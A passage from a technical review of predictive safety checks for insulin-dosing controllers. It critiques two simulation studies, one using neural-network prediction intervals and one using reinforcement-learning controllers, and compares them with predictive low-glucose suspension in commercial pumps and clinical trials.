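where $\eta_d$ is the distance by which true glucose lies outside the intervals, added up over all time steps. If the true curve meets the requirement, $\eta_r$ is the lower end of the score range. If it doesn't, $\eta_r$ is minus the upper end. A high $\eta_r$ therefore means that the check gave the right verdict by a wide margin. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5.

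For a single time step with a true value of 78 mg/dL and a lower limit of 70, an interval of 64 to 92 has an $\eta_r$ of −6 and a loss of 3. An interval of 74 to 82 has an $\eta_r$ of +4 and a loss of −2. Both contain the true value, but the narrower one has a lower loss because it lies entirely above the limit, as the true value does.

The loss also implies a particular coverage. Moving both ends of every interval outward by 1 mg/dL lowers $\eta_r$ by 1, and it lowers $\eta_d$ by 1 for each step at which the true value is still outside. With $\beta = 0.5$, widening lowers the loss only if the intervals miss at more than one step per forecast on average. A 30-minute forecast has ten steps, so if the width could vary freely, the loss would be lowest when the intervals miss at about 10% of steps, although their nominal coverage is 95%. With a $\beta$ of one third, it would be lowest at about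 5%. In practice, the engineer can only choose among a limited number of dropout settings, which also change the center of the forecast. Dong and colleagues don't report the resulting coverage.

They compared three ways of choosing the setting by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect monitor.

| Criterion for the dropout setting | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval contains the whole true curve | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
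| Correct yes-or-no verdict | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| The loss above | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The first criterion favors wide intervals, which often cross a limit when the true curve does not. Tuning to the requirement removes many of these false alarms.

However, this F1 score is a poor measure of safety. It counts a correctly recognized safe curve as a success and gives equal weight to a missed violation and a needless alarm. In the adolescent data, 23% of samples contained a violation. On data with that share, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 77/(77 + 11.5) = 0.87, better than the tuned check's 0.71. In the adult data, 48% of samples contained a violation. The same monitor would score only 0.68 there, so the tuned check's 0.93 is a real improvement.

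### Warning time

Dong and colleagues tested what the intervals add by comparing the check with a monitor that used only the same network's average prediction. The warning time is the time from the first alarm until glucose leaves the range.

| | Warning, average only | Warning, intervals | F1, average only | F1, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 0.78 | 0.71 |
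| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The intervals gave much earlier warnings in every group. But a check that always raised an alarm would give the full 30 minutes of warning, so a long warning time is of little use if accuracy drops, as it did for adolescents. Dong and colleagues suggest that adolescents are harder to predict because their simulated glucose varies more.

The comparison also understates how useful the average prediction could be. The monitor without intervals raises an alarm only when that prediction crosses the limit of 70 mg/dL. Setting the alarm at 80 mg/dL could give earlier warnings from the same prediction. The experiment therefore shows that some allowance for error is necessary, but not that an interval of varying width is better than a fixed buffer.

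For lows alone, the warning in children came an average of 13.1 minutes ahead. If a change in background insulin takes 15 minutes to have any effect, as assumed in the section on horizons, suspending insulin at that point would start to work only after the low had begun.

### Time in range

Dong and colleagues then let the check adjust insulin for seven simulated days. Their baseline was the same conventional controller without the check.

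| | In range (70–180) | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90.9% → 96.3% | 4.8% → 2.4% | 4.3% → 1.3% |
| Adolescents | 80.9% → 85.2% | 4.2% → 3.3% | 14.9% → 11.5% |
| Children | 63.6% → 74.8% | 29.4% → 19.3% | 7.0% → 5.9% |

The gains in time in range were statistically significant in all three groups. Adults gained 78 minutes a day and children gained 161. The number of episodes of low or high glucose also fell in every group, but the fall was significant only for adults. With ten patients per group, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

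*Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ*, a study of an insulin pump for young children, cites a consensus target of spending more than 70% of the time in range and less than 4% below 70 mg/dL. The simulated adults and adolescents met this target on average with the check but not without it. Even with the check, the simulated children spent more than four and a half hours a day below 70 mg/dL, so most of their low blood sugar remained.

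These results don't show how much of the gain came from predicting unsafe states. The baseline lacked both the check and the early meal doses, and Dong and colleagues cite research showing that a dose 15 to 30 minutes before a meal improves glucose control. Giving a third group the early doses without the changes to background insulin would have separated the two effects. The closed-loop test also used the 30 patients whose data trained the networks, so it doesn't show how the check would work for a new patient.

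### The same method in a simulated car

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on a car that follows another along a straight road. The car had to keep its acceleration between −6 and +6 meters per second squared, and the network predicted the next 2 seconds. Compared with the average prediction alone, intervals increased the warning time from 0.13 to 1.70 seconds for a cautious simulated driver and from 0.45 to 1.50 for an aggressive one. In the closed-loop test, the average number of violations fell from 4.9 to 0.5 for the cautious driver and from 4.2 to 0.5 for the aggressive one. Both drove slightly slower, and the average distance to the car in front grew from 14.5 to 20.0 meters for the cautious driver and from 12.6 to 20.3 for the aggressive one.

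Part of this improvement may have a simpler explanation. The adapted controller never applies more than 60% of full throttle or full braking, whatever the network predicts. That limit alone would make hard acceleration and hard braking rarer. It would also weaken braking in an emergency, and hard braking is a violation under the requirement even when it prevents a collision.

### Learned controllers and unfamiliar patients

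The insulin controller in that study was conventional. Kwon and two researchers from that study, Lamp and Feng, tested a check on controllers that learned by trial and error in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their new simulator covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump. In type 2 diabetes, the body still produces some insulin but responds to it weakly. Every 5 minutes, the controller can recommend an insulin dose, food or both, while background insulin stays fixed.

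The researchers trained controllers with eight reinforcement learning algorithms designed to maximize reward while limiting a separate safety cost. They trained each controller on a single simulated patient of one age group and diabetes type, then tested it for a week on nine others. The first two columns of numbers in the table show time in range without the check. The last three show how many percentage points the check added for unseen patients.

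| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
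| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Without the check, seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points on unseen patients. PCPO did badly even on its training patients, so its small improvement on unseen patients doesn't measure how well it generalizes. Training on one patient is a severe test, and controllers trained on many might lose less. Still, the result shows that a safety limit learned during training may hold only for the patient in the training data.

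### A buffer instead of an interval

The check by Kwon and colleagues works as follows.

1. It takes the insulin doses that the controller considers most promising and combines each with every possible amount of food.
2. For each combination, a neural network predicts a single glucose curve. The network has learned several patterns of glucose change and weights them to fit the patient's recent data.
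3. The check flags a combination if the lowest predicted value is below 80 mg/dL or the highest is above a threshold set somewhat below 180.
4. It lowers the probability of the flagged combinations, and the controller selects its action using the new probabilities.

The threshold of 80 mg/dL is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. Requiring a forecast of at least 80 is equivalent to placing a one-sided prediction interval around the forecast, starting 10 mg/dL below it, and requiring the lower end to be at least 70.

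Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for lows. Let $\hat G_\tau$ be predicted glucose at time $\tau$, $G_\tau$ true glucose, and $\varepsilon$ the buffer. Suppose that, for any given action,

$$P\Big(\max_\tau\,(\hat G_\tau - G_\tau) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The probability that the forecast is too high by more than $\varepsilon$ at any point within the horizon is at most $\alpha$. If the check permits an action only when every predicted value is at least $70 + \varepsilon$, true glucose therefore stays at 70 or above throughout the horizon with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For example, when $\varepsilon$ is 10 mg/dL, every predicted value must be at least 80. If none of them is more than 10 too high, no true value can be below 70.

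The theorem is correct, but getting a probability from it requires measuring $\alpha$, which Kwon and colleagues don't do. They chose a buffer of 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL. If errors follow a bell curve around zero with that standard deviation, a forecast is too high by more than the buffer about 1.2% of the time at any given step. But the condition covers the whole horizon, and the network can predict 24 steps, or two hours. Over 24 steps, the union bound allows a probability of up to 28% that at least one forecast is too high by more than the buffer.

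The errors can also be much larger than 4.4 mg/dL. On a separate test set, the average absolute error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the forecast for these children would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 40% of the time. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10% compared with fixed weights. An engineer could instead choose the buffer by conformal prediction, using the largest overestimate in each held-out trajectory. For the children with type 1, that buffer would probably be so large that the check would flag most actions.

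Even a reliable forecast would leave two gaps. First, the condition applies to a given action, but a controller that prefers the dose with the best forecast tends to select doses whose forecasts are too optimistic. Second, the check doesn't forbid the actions it flags. Its penalty divides their odds by a fixed factor, about 148 at the mildest setting. If the check flagged only one action, and that action had a probability of 90%, the penalty would still leave it at 5.7%. If the check flagged every possible action, the probabilities would stay the same. The check also tests only the most promising doses, so flagging all of those makes the untested ones more likely.

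### Between 60 and 80 mg/dL

The predictive check runs only when current glucose is 80 mg/dL or higher. Below 60, a fixed rule takes over, blocking insulin and strongly favoring fast-acting carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, Kwon and colleagues switch the prediction off and rely on the learned controller. They found that small fluctuations in this range made the check overreact, for instance by repeatedly recommending carbohydrates.

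This removes the forecast when the patient is closest to danger. Suppose glucose is 78 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute. It will reach 70 in 4 minutes, but the predictive check won't test the controller's next recommendation. A fixed rule still discourages large doses while glucose is between 70 and 180, and the simulator still rejects any dose when glucose is below 70. Separate thresholds for starting and ending an override might have reduced the repeated corrections without switching off the prediction.

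### Gains and failures

For unseen patients, the check increased time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. The largest gains, about 14 points, were in type 2 diabetes with a pump. The average gain across all eight algorithms was 7.8 points for that group, 4.5 for type 1 and 4.4 for type 2 without a pump. Some of these figures are uncertain because each algorithm had only three training runs. For RCPO in type 2 diabetes with a pump, time in range with the check had a standard deviation of 10.5 points across runs, almost as large as the gain of 12.7.

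The check did little for PCPO because it can only change the probabilities of actions that the controller proposes. If good actions have almost no probability, penalizing some bad actions mostly makes other bad ones more likely. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, three algorithms also had more variable glucose with the check. Kwon and colleagues think the food recommendations caused this by raising glucose suddenly when it was about to get too low.

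They also compared the predictive check with fixed rules that require carbohydrates when glucose is below 70, block insulin doses when it is below 100 and falling, and require a correction dose when it is above 250 and little insulin is still active. The table gives results for two algorithms in type 1 diabetes, with the frequencies of low and high glucose as percentages.

| | No check | Fixed rules | Predictive check |
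|---|---|---|---|
| CPO: time in range | 81.7% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| CPO: lows / highs | 12.4 / 0.3 | 1.8 / 7.1 | 5.5 / 0.2 |
| PPO-Lag: time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| PPO-Lag: lows / highs | 13.3 / 2.0 | 3.5 / 14.2 | 4.0 / 2.4 |

The fixed rules prevented more glucose lows than the predictive check for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes, but they caused many more highs. Kwon and colleagues prefer the predictive check because it balanced lows and highs better overall, including on a risk index that penalizes lows more heavily. The fixed rules might still be better for a patient who has often lost consciousness from low glucose.

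The predictive check intervened in 17 to 34% of decisions, depending on the algorithm, or roughly 50 to 100 times a day. A patient wouldn't notice an intervention that removes a dose from the options, but frequent advice to eat would be a burden. The check also made the test program many times slower, although that matters less for a controller that acts every 5 minutes than for one in a car.

### Pumps that suspend insulin on a forecast

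Pumps in clinical use have applied a similar rule for years. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* describes the Basal-IQ system for Tandem's t:slim X2 pump, which predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead with a simple linear regression. The system suspends background insulin if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or a reading falls below 70 mg/dL. It resumes insulin when glucose begins to rise or after two hours, whichever comes first.

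Suppose glucose has been falling steadily by 0.8 mg/dL per minute and the latest reading is 106. A straight-line forecast gives 82 in half an hour, so the pump keeps delivering insulin. Five minutes later the reading is 102, the forecast is 78, and the pump suspends insulin. Basal-IQ has the same 30-minute horizon as the check by Dong and colleagues and the same 10 mg/dL buffer as the one by Kwon and colleagues, but needs no neural network.

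Medtronic's MiniMed 640G insulin pump uses a glucose limit that the patient sets. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the risk to children and adolescents, the pump suspends insulin if glucose is no more than 70 mg/dL above the limit and is predicted to be no more than 20 mg/dL above it in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump suspends insulin when glucose is at most 130 mg/dL and the forecast is at most 80 mg/dL. The first condition prevents a suspension when glucose is falling fast but still high.

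Older pumps suspended insulin only after glucose reached the limit. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of the two approaches with 1,130 participants. Ten of the studies were randomized, and they lasted from two weeks to a year. Device manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three more, which is a reason for some caution about the results.

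Two randomized trials tested predictive suspension at home or over a long period, and both found that it reduced hypoglycemia. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a six-week trial with 103 people aged 6 to 72. *Reduction in hypoglycemia with the predictive low-Glucose management system* (Abraham, Nicholas and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer trial with adolescents.

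Any suspension can also let glucose rise too far. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review of automatic changes to background insulin, reports that suspension at a threshold reduced lows but led to slightly more high glucose. A long suspension can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, which is one reason for the two-hour limit. *Severe Hypoglycemia* reports that ketoacidosis was rare with threshold suspension.

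A system that only suspends insulin can prevent low glucose but can't treat high glucose. Newer pumps also increase insulin when glucose is high, and researchers now compare them with predictive suspension. *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC vs PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in 109 people who had already used a newer pump for six months. *Improved Glycemic Outcomes With Medtronic MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Delivery* (Collyns, Meier and colleagues, 2021) found better glucose control with the newer kind of pump in a trial where each participant used both.

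One of the newer systems is Tandem's Control-IQ. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that Control-IQ reduced time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 0.42 percentage points, or about 6 minutes a day. The reduction was 0.57 points at night and 0.22 points during the day, but the daytime reduction was not statistically significant.

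These effects are much smaller than in the simulations. In the test by Dong and colleagues, time below 70 fell by 2.4 percentage points for adults and 10.1 for children. The larger drops don't show that the learned check is better, because the comparison treatments differed and the simulated children began with 29.4% of their time below 70, more than seven times the consensus target, so they had far more room to improve.

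### What the simulations leave out

Both studies used the same simulator to generate the predictor's training data and to test the check, so the test patients followed the same equations as the training data. A real patient's glucose also responds to illness, stress and other influences that a simulator may represent poorly or not at all.

Both systems also receive information about meals that a real system may lack. The controller by Dong and colleagues receives the time of the next planned meal, and the one by Kwon and colleagues receives both its time and size. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. An unannounced meal mostly leads to high glucose, but a planned meal that doesn't take place is more dangerous. If a patient gets 4 units of insulin 45 minutes before dinner and then misses dinner, the dose could lower glucose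 by 160 mg/dL, assuming 40 mg/dL per unit as in the earlier examples.

Kwon and colleagues include some sensor errors, such as random noise, missing readings and a slow drift of up to 10%. Even this drift can use up most of the buffer. If the sensor reads 10% too high, a true level of 72 mg/dL appears as 79, so the forecast starts 7 mg/dL too high.

Neither study describes a test with a blocked pump tube. When the tube is blocked, the program records insulin that never reaches the patient. A safety check that relies on those records may then predict that glucose will be too low and withhold insulin from a patient who already has too little.

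The simulated patients also follow advice more reliably than people do. When Kwon and colleagues had them accept each recommendation only half the time, CPO's time in range with the check fell from 83.4% to 80.8%, which was still 3.6 points higher than without the check. The check's benefit to CRPO fell from 9.2 points to 2.9. But the test modeled refusals as random, whereas a sleeping patient might miss every recommendation for hours, including the one to eat.

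The trials of predictive suspension took place under many of these conditions, with real meals, sensors and sleep, so they provide stronger evidence for straight-line prediction with a 10 mg/dL buffer than the simulations do for a learned predictor. Neither simulation study compared its check with that simple rule. Running the Basal-IQ rule on the same simulated patients would be an easy way to find out whether a neural network with calibrated intervals prevents any lows that the simple rule misses.
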